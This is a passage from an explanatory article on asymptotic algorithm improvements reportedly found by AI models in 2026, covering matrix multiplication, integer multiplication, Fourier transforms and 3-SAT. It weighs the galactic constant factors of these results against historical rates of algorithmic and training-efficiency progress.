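4. Multiplying these polynomials takes only 2p − 1 multiplications. About n^ω multiplications yield a matrix product of value n³, so r multiplications yield a value of at most r^(3/ω). Hence p^(4/3) ≤ (2p − 1)^(3/ω) for every p. For large p this requires 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4.

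The second step depends on another construction from OpenAI's proof. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains that two multiplications of A by polynomials of length q can be converted into one by a polynomial of length q + 1 and one by a polynomial of length q − 1.

OpenAI stated the bound for complex numbers, and Amanov and colleagues extended it to every field (any number system with the usual four operations). Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, with an argument that also uses tensor value. Amanov and colleagues found that the same ideas give the best possible exponent for some rectangular shapes. For example, multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix takes about n⁴ operations, and the exponent can't be lower because the answer has n⁴ entries.

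### An explicit algorithm

OpenAI's 13-page proof shows that fast algorithms exist but doesn't construct any. It gives "no competitive finite matrix size", as quoted in *What the Machine Invented* (2026). Within four weeks, two researchers had turned the proof into explicit algorithms. Shpilka posted one on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), and Pass posted another on 30 October.

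Pass extended the three-for-one trick so that c multiplications produce c + 2 products, with slightly longer polynomials. Applying this in many variables at once multiplies the gain. Each round then replaces products of large matrices with products of smaller ones, whose entries are longer polynomials. After enough rounds the matrices have a fixed size and almost all the remaining work is polynomial multiplication, which is cheap. Read as a whole, the procedure is a set of formulas like Strassen's, which multiplies v-by-v matrices with r multiplications for some fixed v and r. For a given c, the exponent can come as close as one likes to

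(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, already below the August record. It is 2.261 with c = 100 and 2.251 with c = 1,000, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

Pass used OpenAI's Codex extensively to understand the original proof and explore constructions. An AI system called Aristotle wrote a Lean version in a single run. That version covers the formulas and the operation count in about 3,600 lines, compared with 20,700 for OpenAI's formalization of the bound.

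The algorithm is explicit but galactic (faster only on matrices too large to use in practice), as Pass points out. With the parameters in the proof, v has to be more than 10¹⁰⁰ for Pass's formulas to achieve any exponent below 3, which is the exponent of the ordinary method. Pass chose those parameters to make the proof simple, so a more careful version could reduce v, but it would have to reduce v enormously to make the algorithm practical.

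### The lower bound

Amanov and colleagues proved in October that no combination of the ingredients in OpenAI's proof could give an exponent below 9/4, which left open whether another method could. Many researchers expected the exponent, ω, to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page preprint of 24 November in which OpenAI's model settled the question by showing that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field.

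The theorem is about arithmetic circuits. A circuit is a fixed list of steps, each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two inputs, constants or earlier results. It can't branch, and its outputs must equal the matrix product as an algebraic identity, for all possible entries. For every n ≥ 2, such a circuit needs at least

n^(9/4)/2

multiplications and divisions, even if additions cost nothing. Earlier lower bounds, such as Bläser's, were only constant multiples of n² and so said nothing about the exponent.

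The proof is by contradiction. It considers networks of simple components that test whether all the words in a list are different. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to shrink these networks repeatedly. A separate theorem limits how small they can get, so no such algorithm exists.

Lean checked a slightly different statement, about circuits that can add, subtract and multiply but not divide, with each operation counted as one unit. It confirmed that the exponent for these circuits is 9/4 over every field. Strassen proved in 1973 that leaving out division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. Lean's check doesn't include the exact bound of n^(9/4)/2. An outside group rebuilt the proof from Lean's standard mathematics library and ran it through two separate checking programs, which both accepted it (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element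 distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

People contributed much less to this result than to the one in August, for which they provided the theorem, the optimization problem and most of the gain. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 research questions, and each result selected for publication took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to the Chinese news report *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (凤凰网, 2026).

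### What each step is worth

The table shows n^exponent for matrices with a million rows. It ignores constant factors, which for the last four entries are enormous.

| Method | Exponent | Operations at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1,000,000 trillion |
| Strassen (1969) | 2.807 | 69,800 trillion |
| AlphaEvolve, 4-by-4 (2025) | 2.792 | 56,900 trillion |
| AlphaTensor, modulo 2 only (2022) | 2.777 | 46,100 trillion |
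| Alman and colleagues (2025) | 2.371339 | 169.1 trillion |
| Dupont and colleagues (August 2026) | 2.371177 | 168.7 trillion |
| Zadeh (October 2026) | 2.371159 | 168.6 trillion |
| OpenAI (October 2026) | 2.25 | 31.6 trillion |

The August step reduces the operation count by about 0.2%, and AlphaEvolve accounts for less than 0.1 percentage points of that. The step is an asymptotic improvement on the previous best bound, but even ignoring constant factors, it would halve the work only for matrices with about 10¹⁸⁵⁸ rows. The October follow-up reduces the count by about 0.02%. Lowering the exponent from the August bound to 9/4 reduces the count by a factor of 5.3, which is about 750 times the August reduction on a logarithmic scale.

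None of these savings is available on a real machine. Zadeh notes that the exponent alone doesn't determine the crossover size, and nobody has published a practical crossover size for any of the last four methods.

The crossover is less extreme for the 4-by-4 methods. A later variant of AlphaEvolve's algorithm, which doesn't need complex numbers, takes about 12.1·n^2.792 operations on large n-by-n matrices, while Strassen's takes about 7·n^2.807. If both recurse down to single numbers, the newer one needs fewer operations only above about 9 × 10¹⁵ rows. Only Strassen's method has a realistic crossover. If only arithmetic is counted, one round of its formulas already saves a little at n = 16, taking 7,872 operations instead of the standard method's 7,936.

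AI hardware mostly uses the ordinary method. GPUs and Google's TPUs have built-in units that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the results. Programs divide large matrices into tiles that fit these units, as does the kernel that AlphaEvolve tuned for Gemini. One round of Strassen's formulas saves at most an eighth of the multiplications, but it requires more additions. Because the units do a multiplication and an addition together, replacing multiplications with additions saves less time than one would expect from the operation count. The extra additions also require moving whole blocks through memory, and they can increase rounding errors in the low-precision numbers that AI models use.

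### What remains to gain

The lower bound rules out any further reduction of the exponent for circuits of this kind. If ω had been 2, a future algorithm could have reduced the count for matrices with a million rows by another factor of about 32. The remaining gap is between n^(9/4)/2 and n^(9/4+γ), where γ can be arbitrarily small. An algorithm could still make an asymptotic improvement within that gap, for instance by removing a logarithmic factor, but the gain would grow more slowly than any power of n.

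As with sorting, the bound applies to one model of computation. It doesn't cover programs that use the individual bits of the numbers or accept approximate answers, or matrices with a special structure, such as those that are mostly zeros. Many algorithms for networks and systems of equations have running times that depend on ω, and faster matrix multiplication can no longer lower their exponents. Maier points out that those problems may still have better algorithms that work in some other way.

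The bound also leaves room for much faster methods at the sizes that matter for AI. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the ordinary method takes 69 billion multiplications, while the minimum set by the new theorem is only 67 million, about a thousand times fewer. Strassen's recursion, carried down to single entries, reduces the count by a factor of five. A set of formulas for small blocks with an exponent of 2.6 would reduce it by a factor of 28, though that exponent is still well above the record. Nobody knows whether such formulas exist, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

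## Can the other asymptotic algorithms found by AI be used?

In the autumn of 2026, AI also lowered the best known growth rates for multiplying whole numbers, computing Fourier transforms and solving logical formulas. None of these algorithms is yet useful at a realistic input size. Some have enormous constant factors, and others would save very little even if their constant factors were small.

### Multiplying whole numbers

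In July 2026, the fastest way to multiply two large numbers was still an open question (Murtagh, *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, 2026). The best known algorithm, from Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (2021), took O(n log n) steps to multiply n-bit numbers, and most experts believed nobody could improve its growth rate. An OpenAI preprint dated 23 September lowered the bound to O(n(log n)^(1−ε)), where ε is 2⁻¹⁸².

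To multiply 12 by 34, one can multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other and add the products that share a position. This gives 3, 10 and 8, which become 408 after carrying. A program can avoid most of these products by using Fourier transforms, as it can when blurring an image, and then do the carrying. For million-bit numbers, it might split each number into 50,000 pieces of 20 bits, and each transform would take about 16 rounds. A round takes roughly n steps and the number of rounds grows with log n, so the total is about n log n steps.

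Vitalik Buterin explains how OpenAI's algorithm computes the same transform in a different way:

1. It uses a list whose length is a product of different primes and arranges the values in a grid with one axis per prime. For example, 15 values form a 3-by-5 grid. Transforming every row and then every column gives the transform of the whole list.
2. It breaks each short transform into multiplications of single values and "butterflies", which are steps that combine two values.
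3. Instead of finishing one axis before starting the next, it does the butterflies on all axes together. Simultaneous butterflies on k axes amount to a Walsh transform, which takes sums and differences of 2^k numbers along each of k axes in turn.
4. It does these Walsh transforms in large batches, which takes slightly less work than doing them one by one.

The saving in the last step comes from letting transforms share work. We can use k bits to record which axes a transform has finished, so a complete transform goes from 000…0 to 111…1 in k steps. A second transform may start at 100…0 instead, as long as it ends with every bit flipped, at 011…1. If the two could swap places at the start, the first would go from 100…0 to 111…1 and the second from 000…0 to 011…1, so each would need only k − 1 steps.

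Swapping two transforms requires adding and subtracting their values, which works only if both are complete along the same axes. Making two transforms match takes two extra steps, which cancels the saving, but a tiny saving remains when there are many transforms and many axes.

The preprint was part of a release of 372 mathematical results on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. David Harvey, who co-designed the 2021 algorithm, spent two weeks studying the multiplication result with help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), he judged the result plausible but had not checked the details. As of 20 October, he knew of no Lean proof of it.

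Harvey objects to jokes about the size of ε because the largest previous improvement since 1971 had removed less than a factor of log log n, and any fixed power of log n eventually exceeds that. This is true of growth rates, but the power of log n only becomes larger when n is far too large to write down.

OpenAI's algorithm also disproves a conjecture about sending data through networks. *Complexity of integer multiplication almost solved* describes a proof that, if the conjecture is true, multiplication circuits need at least on the order of n log n gates. The algorithm also works as a circuit, and it uses asymptotically fewer gates than that.

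### The Fourier transform itself

OpenAI's November result on the Fourier transform is a much larger improvement. It reduces the number of operations a circuit needs for N samples from N·log N to about N·(log N)^(1/2+γ), where γ can be any positive number, however small. The paper also proves that circuits of this type need at least a constant times N·√(log N) operations.

According to Maier, the faster method again starts from batches of Walsh transforms. With suitable changes of sign, a low-degree polynomial predicts the result exactly at almost every position. The few exceptions are known in advance, and the algorithm corrects them separately. Lean has checked both the method and the lower bound. A blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the formal proof on an Apple computer in about four hours, and it passed again.

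Even with no overhead, the saving would be small. For a million samples, log₂N is about 20, so the operation count could fall by a factor of about √20, or 4.5. A tenfold saving would require 2¹⁰⁰ samples, or about 10³⁰. The paper gives no explicit constants for the new circuits, and the model excludes the time spent moving data, which takes up most of the running time of real Fourier programs.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

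3-SAT is satisfiability for formulas whose clauses each have three variables, such as "a or b or not c". Exhaustive search tries up to 2^n combinations of values for n variables. Randomized algorithms designed by people take about 1.307^n steps, which for 100 variables is about 400 billion instead of 10³⁰. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no algorithm for 3-SAT can reduce the base of the exponential below some number greater than 1. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

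OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October that their models had refuted the hypothesis. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that both companies date the discovery to 16 October and checked their proofs in Lean. The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, so for any constant k, the running time is below 2^(n/k) once n is large enough.

Voss also reports that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than exhaustive search only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, and attributes this figure to Anthropic's analysis without giving the calculation. Recht reports 10^(10²⁵) variables for OpenAI's algorithm, so the two figures don't conflict. Both are crossovers with exhaustive search, and the crossover with the 1.307^n algorithms would be higher still.

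The refutation affects theory more immediately. Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems have no faster algorithms, and researchers now have to find out which of those conclusions still hold.

The first new application, *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026), appeared within a day. It uses the counting method behind the refutation to find the smallest prime factor of a number N without randomness. The program counts the divisors that start with given bits, which lets it work out a factor bit by bit. It runs in time N^o(1), a bound checked in Lean. The best previous bound for deterministic factoring was N^(1/5+o(1)), or roughly 2⁴¹⁰ steps for a 2,048-bit number.

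This is a large gain over the best deterministic algorithm, but not necessarily over factoring software. The methods people use to factor large numbers already take N^o(1) steps, though they rely on randomness or unproved assumptions.

### Algorithms for quantum computers

Buterin's list of AI discoveries also includes a quantum algorithm from Anthropic for structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and a structured lattice has extra algebraic symmetry. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on how hard it is to solve problems about structured lattices, such as finding a point close to the origin.

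Anthropic's algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n = 1,024, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂n) is 2¹⁰⁰, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for the exponential 2^n. But 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second, so a quasi-polynomial bound alone doesn't show that an attack is feasible. Feasibility also depends on the exact exponent, the constant factor and the number of reliable qubits (quantum bits) in future machines.

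AI also contributed to a faster quantum Fourier transform, a step in the main quantum algorithm for factoring. *Improved Exact and Approximate Quantum Fourier Transforms from Multiplication* (Kayal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) credits the main proof ideas to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers corrected errors in these ideas and simplified the arguments. With the 2021 multiplication algorithm, the exact transform on q qubits now takes O(q log q) gates instead of O(q(log q)²), and OpenAI's multiplication bound would lower this slightly. The exact circuit needs a rotation by a special angle that depends on q, and nobody knows how to compute that angle efficiently.

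The approximate version replaces this rotation with standard gates, but choosing those gates still requires the angle. At practical sizes, it also gains nothing from asymptotically fast multiplication, because the numbers it multiplies are only a few dozen bits long. Their length is proportional to log₂(q/ε), where ε is now the allowed error. With 2,048 qubits and an error of one in a million, that logarithm is 31.

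| Problem | Previous bound | New bound | Source of the new algorithm | Check | Reported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying n-bit numbers | n log n | n(log n)^(1−ε), ε = 2⁻¹⁸² | OpenAI | Harvey: plausible | None |
| Fourier transform of N samples | N log N | N(log N)^(1/2+γ) | OpenAI | Lean | None |
| 3-SAT with n variables | about 1.307^n | 2^o(n) | OpenAI and Anthropic | Lean | Above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables |
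| Factoring N without randomness | N^(1/5+o(1)) | N^o(1) | Rousseau, using AI's counting method | Lean | None |
| Exact quantum Fourier transform on q qubits | q(log q)² | q log q | AI models and Kayal and colleagues | The human authors | None |

### Where the huge constants come from

The multiplication algorithm saves work only when its Walsh transforms have many axes. In the version that Buterin describes, each axis needs a different prime, so the shortest list for k axes contains as many values as the product of the first k odd primes. Ten axes require about 100 billion values, and a hundred require about 10²²².

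OpenAI's algorithm also builds directly on the 2021 algorithm, which was already galactic. In a blog post on fast multiplication, Henry (2025) puts the 2021 algorithm's crossover above 2^(1729¹²), where 1729¹² is about 7 × 10³⁸.

For 3-SAT, the size of the crossover implies an even larger constant. An algorithm that takes C·2^(n/2) steps overtakes exhaustive search at n = 2·log₂C variables, so even a constant of 10³⁰ would put the crossover at only about 200 variables. For a crossover at 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, C would need more than 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ digits. Making every step a trillion times faster would lower that crossover by just 80 variables, so making such an algorithm practical would require a different construction rather than ordinary tuning.

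Proofs about growth rates also give their designers no reason to keep constants small, as with the parameters that Pass chose for matrix multiplication.

### Does later work shrink them?

Later work has improved the growth rates much faster than the constants. Volunteers collect improvements to OpenAI's multiplication bound in a GitHub repository, where they call the saving in the exponent κ. It started at 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The repository's description gives a value above 2⁻¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, an entry by the user 1337isnot1337, raised it to 0.0030. These bounds assume that OpenAI's general construction is correct.

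That improves κ by a factor of about 10⁵², but the algorithm remains useless in practice. With κ = 0.0030 and no increase in constants, it would save 1.1% of the work on a trillion-bit number. Halving the work would require log₂n to be about 2 × 10¹⁰⁰.

Big O Speedrun shows that the competition rewards better asymptotic bounds. For each problem, it lists the classic bound, the first AI bound and the latest bound, and labels claims that people or Lean have verified, but it doesn't list the crossover size. An explicit algorithm or a shorter proof can still be a step towards usable code, but Pass achieved both for matrix multiplication and the algorithm remained galactic.

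Algorithms designed by people have also varied in usefulness. Anatoly Karatsuba's multiplication method of 1960 becomes faster than the school method for numbers of about 10⁹⁶, according to Henry, well within the range that encryption uses. *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019) notes that the O(n log n log log n) algorithm Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published in 1971 became heavily used in GNU's library for large numbers. The 2021 algorithm improved on the growth rate of Schönhage and Strassen's by only a log log n factor and has no practical use. The starting point for AI's multiplication algorithm was already beyond the human algorithms that are useful in practice.

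Someone who wants to simplify an algorithm first has to understand it. Anthropic's Lean proof about 3-SAT has roughly 152,000 lines, and at the end of October Rousseau knew of no explanation that a person could read. After two weeks of hard work, Harvey understood only a small part of the multiplication paper, while Claude Fable could answer detailed questions about it within minutes. Models may therefore be better able than people to simplify these results.

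### Can models simplify algorithms?

In *Can LLMs be Used to Simplify Algorithms?*, El-Hayek, Henzinger and Zheng (2026) tested this in July on ten algorithms designed by people. They gave each model a research paper and asked for a simpler algorithm or proof, once telling it not to look for solutions online and once without that instruction. They read all 60 answers themselves.

| Outcome (20 answers per model) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.5 or 3.6 |
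|---|---|---|---|
| New simplification | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Simplification already published | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Correct, but no simpler algorithm | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Gave up | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong or impossible to verify | 3 | 1 | 17 |

The new simplifications covered three of the ten problems, and one of the three was minor. Gemini usually answered within minutes, while the other two models took up to 250 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes were hard to find.

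One of the two significant simplifications is to an algorithm for finding the smallest set of connections whose removal splits a network in two. An earlier algorithm repeatedly trims clusters of points and then shaves them. GPT-5.6 Sol replaced both operations with one stricter round of shaving. The new algorithm is simpler, but its running time is still m^(1+o(1)) for a network with m connections.

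The other concerns colouring the points of a network so that no two neighbours match. The task is to give each point a short list of allowed colours without looking at the network. The original method needs lists of O(log n) colours for n points, but its proof is long. Claude found a method that has a short proof and uses lists of O(log n · log Δ) colours on average, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any point has. The best previous method with a short proof needed O((log n)²). With a million points and Δ = 10,000, the new lists would be about a third shorter than that method's if the constant factors were equal.

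These results show that models can remove steps from an algorithm or shorten its proof. El-Hayek and colleagues judged simplicity by reading and didn't time any programs, so the effect on crossover sizes is unknown. In the hardest case, none of the six answers provided a simpler alternative to the linear-time method Bernard Chazelle published in 1991 for dividing a polygon into triangles. Geometers have repeatedly asked for a simpler linear-time method that doesn't use randomness.

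### Running times that Lean can check

A proof can establish how an algorithm's running time grows with input size, which timing programs can't do. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes an algorithm and then proves a bound on its running time in Lean. The system never compares algorithms by running them.

The algorithms search for the best of many candidates, such as strings of n bits, and learn only a score for each candidate they try. The model defines a "potential", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the search is from its goal. It then has to prove that every try has at least a probability p of reducing the potential by some amount d, and that steps in the wrong direction are rare enough. The expected number of tries is then at most

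4/(d·p)

If both d and p are 1/n, the bound is 4n². For n = 100 that is 40,000 tries, while random search could need about 2¹⁰⁰.

In 12 of 15 runs on eight types of problem, the system produced an algorithm with a complete proof. For CycleUncover, it found one that takes O(n²) tries, where a standard evolutionary algorithm takes exponentially many. The standard algorithm changes random bits and keeps the result if the score doesn't fall, so it is a much weaker baseline than the best possible algorithm. On LeadingOnes, a standard test problem, the system only matched the classical O(n²). When Lehre asked for an algorithm and proof together instead of in stages, the model copied random search or left the proof incomplete.

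The bounds are on the number of tries, so an algorithm could do an exponential amount of calculation between two tries without affecting its official running time. Only nine of the 12 complete runs had a polynomial bound that didn't depend on leaving such calculation uncounted.

Still, a bound like 4/(d·p) has an explicit constant, unlike the 2026 results on multiplication and Fourier transforms. If a model had to prove a bound with explicit constants on the total number of machine operations, anyone could calculate an input size above which the new algorithm was certain to beat a known one. A search could then reward models for lowering that size.

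### Candidates at ordinary sizes

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) reports several improved bounds that researchers found with Google's Gemini models. One is for the Chamfer distance, which measures how much two sets of points differ by adding up the distance from each point in one set to the nearest point in the other. Programs use it to compare three-dimensional shapes. Comparing every pair of points takes quadratic time, and sets with millions of points are common, so a lower growth rate could matter. The improvements in the collection also draw on familiar techniques such as quadtrees, which repeatedly divide space into quarters and are already used in everyday software. Timing the new algorithm against existing Chamfer programs would show whether it is faster in practice.

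Code-breaking may be a clearer case, because key length fixes the input size. In December Buterin mentioned a rumoured attack on elliptic-curve encryption that takes about n^(1/3) steps, where the best general attack takes about n^(1/2). For a key size in common use, n is about 2²⁵⁶, so the number of steps would fall from 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁸⁵, a reduction of about seven trillion-fold. The attack would still take a huge amount of computation, but only a constant factor larger than seven trillion would cancel the gain.

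## How does the record compare with algorithms designed by people?

Sherry and Thompson counted how often people have lowered the best known growth rate for a problem. They compared computer-science courses at 20 leading universities and chose 11 fields, such as cryptography, databases and robotics. They then took one textbook per field for each decade since the 1960s, or 57 in total, because some fields had no textbooks in the early decades. They defined an "algorithm family" for each problem that a textbook treated as important and at least one research paper had addressed. Comparison sorting, for example, is a family of 18 algorithms, including merge sort. They found 113 families, with an average of eight algorithms each.

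Most of these algorithms did not count as improvements, because Sherry and Thompson required a lower growth rate in the worst case. They found 163 that did, an average of 1.44 for each of the 113 problem families. That is about two a year across all families from 1940 to 2019. The count leaves out approximate algorithms, quantum algorithms, and methods that only save memory or spread the same work over more processors.

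Progress was fastest in the 1970s, when people improved 34% of the families already known. The share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had already reached the theoretical optimum, that the easier improvements had run out, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods.

The size of the gains varied widely. Finding the best layout for a binary search tree first took exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to cubic time, and Hu and Tucker published a method the same year that reduced it to n log n. About 14% of algorithm families had gains on this scale, equivalent to more than 1,000% a year. Just under half showed little or no gain even on large inputs. Some of these families did get better algorithms, but Sherry and Thompson counted a change from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective gain. Going from 2^(2n) steps to 2^n,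 for example, is a huge reduction, but neither algorithm could finish with a billion items.

They also compared each family's average yearly gain with the improvement in processors from 1978 to 2017:

| Input size | Median gain per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median family beat hardware only on inputs of more than about a trillion items.

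The number of improvements AI has made recently is far above this base rate. Between late September and late November 2026, AI lowered the best known growth rates for four textbook problems: matrix multiplication, whole-number multiplication, the Fourier transform and 3-SAT.

The comparison reverses when it is based on usable speed. Sherry and Thompson's formula ignores constant factors, which mattered little for the families they could check but matters a great deal here. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the formula would give a 2.3-fold speedup for the step from the August 2026 exponent to 9/4, although no program has become faster. Sherry and Thompson mention earlier record-setting matrix algorithms as a similar exception, since nobody seems to have implemented them.

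### Faster solvers for hard problems

Software can also improve a great deal on problems whose worst-case running time stays exponential. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at satisfiability solvers, game-playing programs, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. The gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

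Some programs for mixed-integer programming, in which certain variables must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed each year on the same hardware, a rate that would make them about a thousand times faster in ten years. Satisfiability solvers improved more slowly, by 5–15% a year in competitions held between 2007 and 2011. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo rating points a year over four decades, with about half of the gain due to hardware.

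Grace found that progress usually came in small steps and looked fairly smooth from year to year. Sherry and Thompson found rare, large jumps, but they counted new growth rates, while Grace mostly tracked the performance of working programs. A solver can get faster with every release without any change in its worst-case growth rate.

Grace warns that several of these areas, including mixed-integer programming, attracted attention because they had improved quickly. The satisfiability competitions are better evidence because the organizers chose the problems before anyone knew the results. Surveys that used test problems chosen afterwards found much faster progress.

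### What made AI training more efficient?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI training by how much less computation a model needs to reach the same performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for language models fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the gain to particular inventions.

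The first experiments were ablations, which replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more computation training then takes. They used a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters. Each training run had to reach the same loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
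|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

Multiplying such figures exaggerates the total. The separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs (an older type of neural network) to transformers, multiply to 21.7, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might work worse than in a Model T. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models raises the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

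The explanation they propose is that some gains grow with the amount of computation. They trained a series of LSTMs and transformers, the largest with 20 to 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each. Let C be the amount of computation, and let ε be the part of the loss above 1.9, the floor they assumed no model could get below. The fits were

LSTM: ε ≈ 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Transformer: ε ≈ 86.2·C^(−0.093)

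Solving for C shows that the computation needed to reach a given ε grows as (1/ε)^14.9 for the LSTM and (1/ε)^10.8 for the transformer. Halving ε therefore takes about 31,000 times as much computation with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach ε = 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

This looks like an asymptotic speedup, with 1/ε in place of the input size. As with Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, a lower exponent makes the advantage grow without limit. The post-2017 changes to the transformer behave like constant-factor speedups. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them at once, the exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089.

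The exponents come from experiments, so unlike the asymptotic speedups of computer science, they are not guaranteed to hold at larger scales. The transformer was also well ahead in the small experiments, whereas a galactic algorithm is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing computation better between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended increasing model size much faster than the amount of data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow at the same rate. The inefficiency of following the older advice increases with scale, although not as a simple power of C at first.

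At the amount of computation used for notable models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives an extrapolated gain of 352-fold, the better balance 3.7-fold, and everything else about 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, the first two changes, whose gains depend on the amount of computation, account for 88% of the total. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold.

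The choice of baseline also matters more when gains depend on scale. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The same models' gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so by that measure the rate of progress is zero.

### How firm is the estimate?

The 2023 figure extends the fitted curves to compute budgets about 100,000 times larger than those in the experiments, so small errors in the exponents change it greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range.

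Researchers have also put far more effort into scaling transformers than LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, as they did for plain gradient descent, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for transformers. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data quality either. In one large comparison, most of the historical web datasets were within a factor of three of each other, but a newer dataset's creators claimed a tenfold gain.

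The 22,000-fold estimate is uncertain too. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that it may be about ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to use more computation, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If so, the figure would be about 2,200, which is below Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360, and there would be no missing gain to explain.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large scales, but suggest that this partly reflects what people chose to work on and may not be a permanent property of AI algorithms. Companies were expanding their computing budgets, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work best on large budgets, and could test them. If budgets had stayed fixed, the same researchers might have found more methods that help small training runs.

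Cunningham and colleagues also collect newer estimates. For the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, Ho's 2024 study implies that efficiency improves 3× a year. Gundlach and colleagues' results correspond to about 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the largest. Estimates that also cover later stages are higher, at 3.5× a year in a 2025 study and 10× in one from February 2026. The recent figures are hard to check because the amount of computation used for models released since 2024 is uncertain.

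### Has AI changed the pace?

If AI were already speeding up the search for better algorithms, long-running records should be improving faster. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, tested this for METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do. Their note of 14 August covers seven series on optimization:

| Series | Progress up to August 2026 | Credited to AI |
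|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun: time to train a small language model | About 700-fold since 2019 | Five records, a small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun: time to train an image classifier | Latest record about 23% faster than the previous one | The latest record |
| Hutter Prize: compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi: speed of a mixed-integer programming solver | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in four yearly releases | None |
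| MIPLIB: best solutions to a library of such problems | Busiest in late 2019 and early 2020 | None |
| Stockfish: strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | One 0.6% speed improvement |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | Down by 0.0024 since 2010 | None |

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of them. Gurobi's four releases together made the solver only 1.4 times faster, a much slower pace than the yearly doubling Grace reported for some earlier solvers. Other kinds of discovery had sped up. For instance, the developers of the file-transfer program cURL disclosed 9 security flaws in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026.

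Some of the series were unlikely to show an effect of AI by August, because Gurobi's last data point was its 2025 release and the Hutter Prize has too few records to show a trend.

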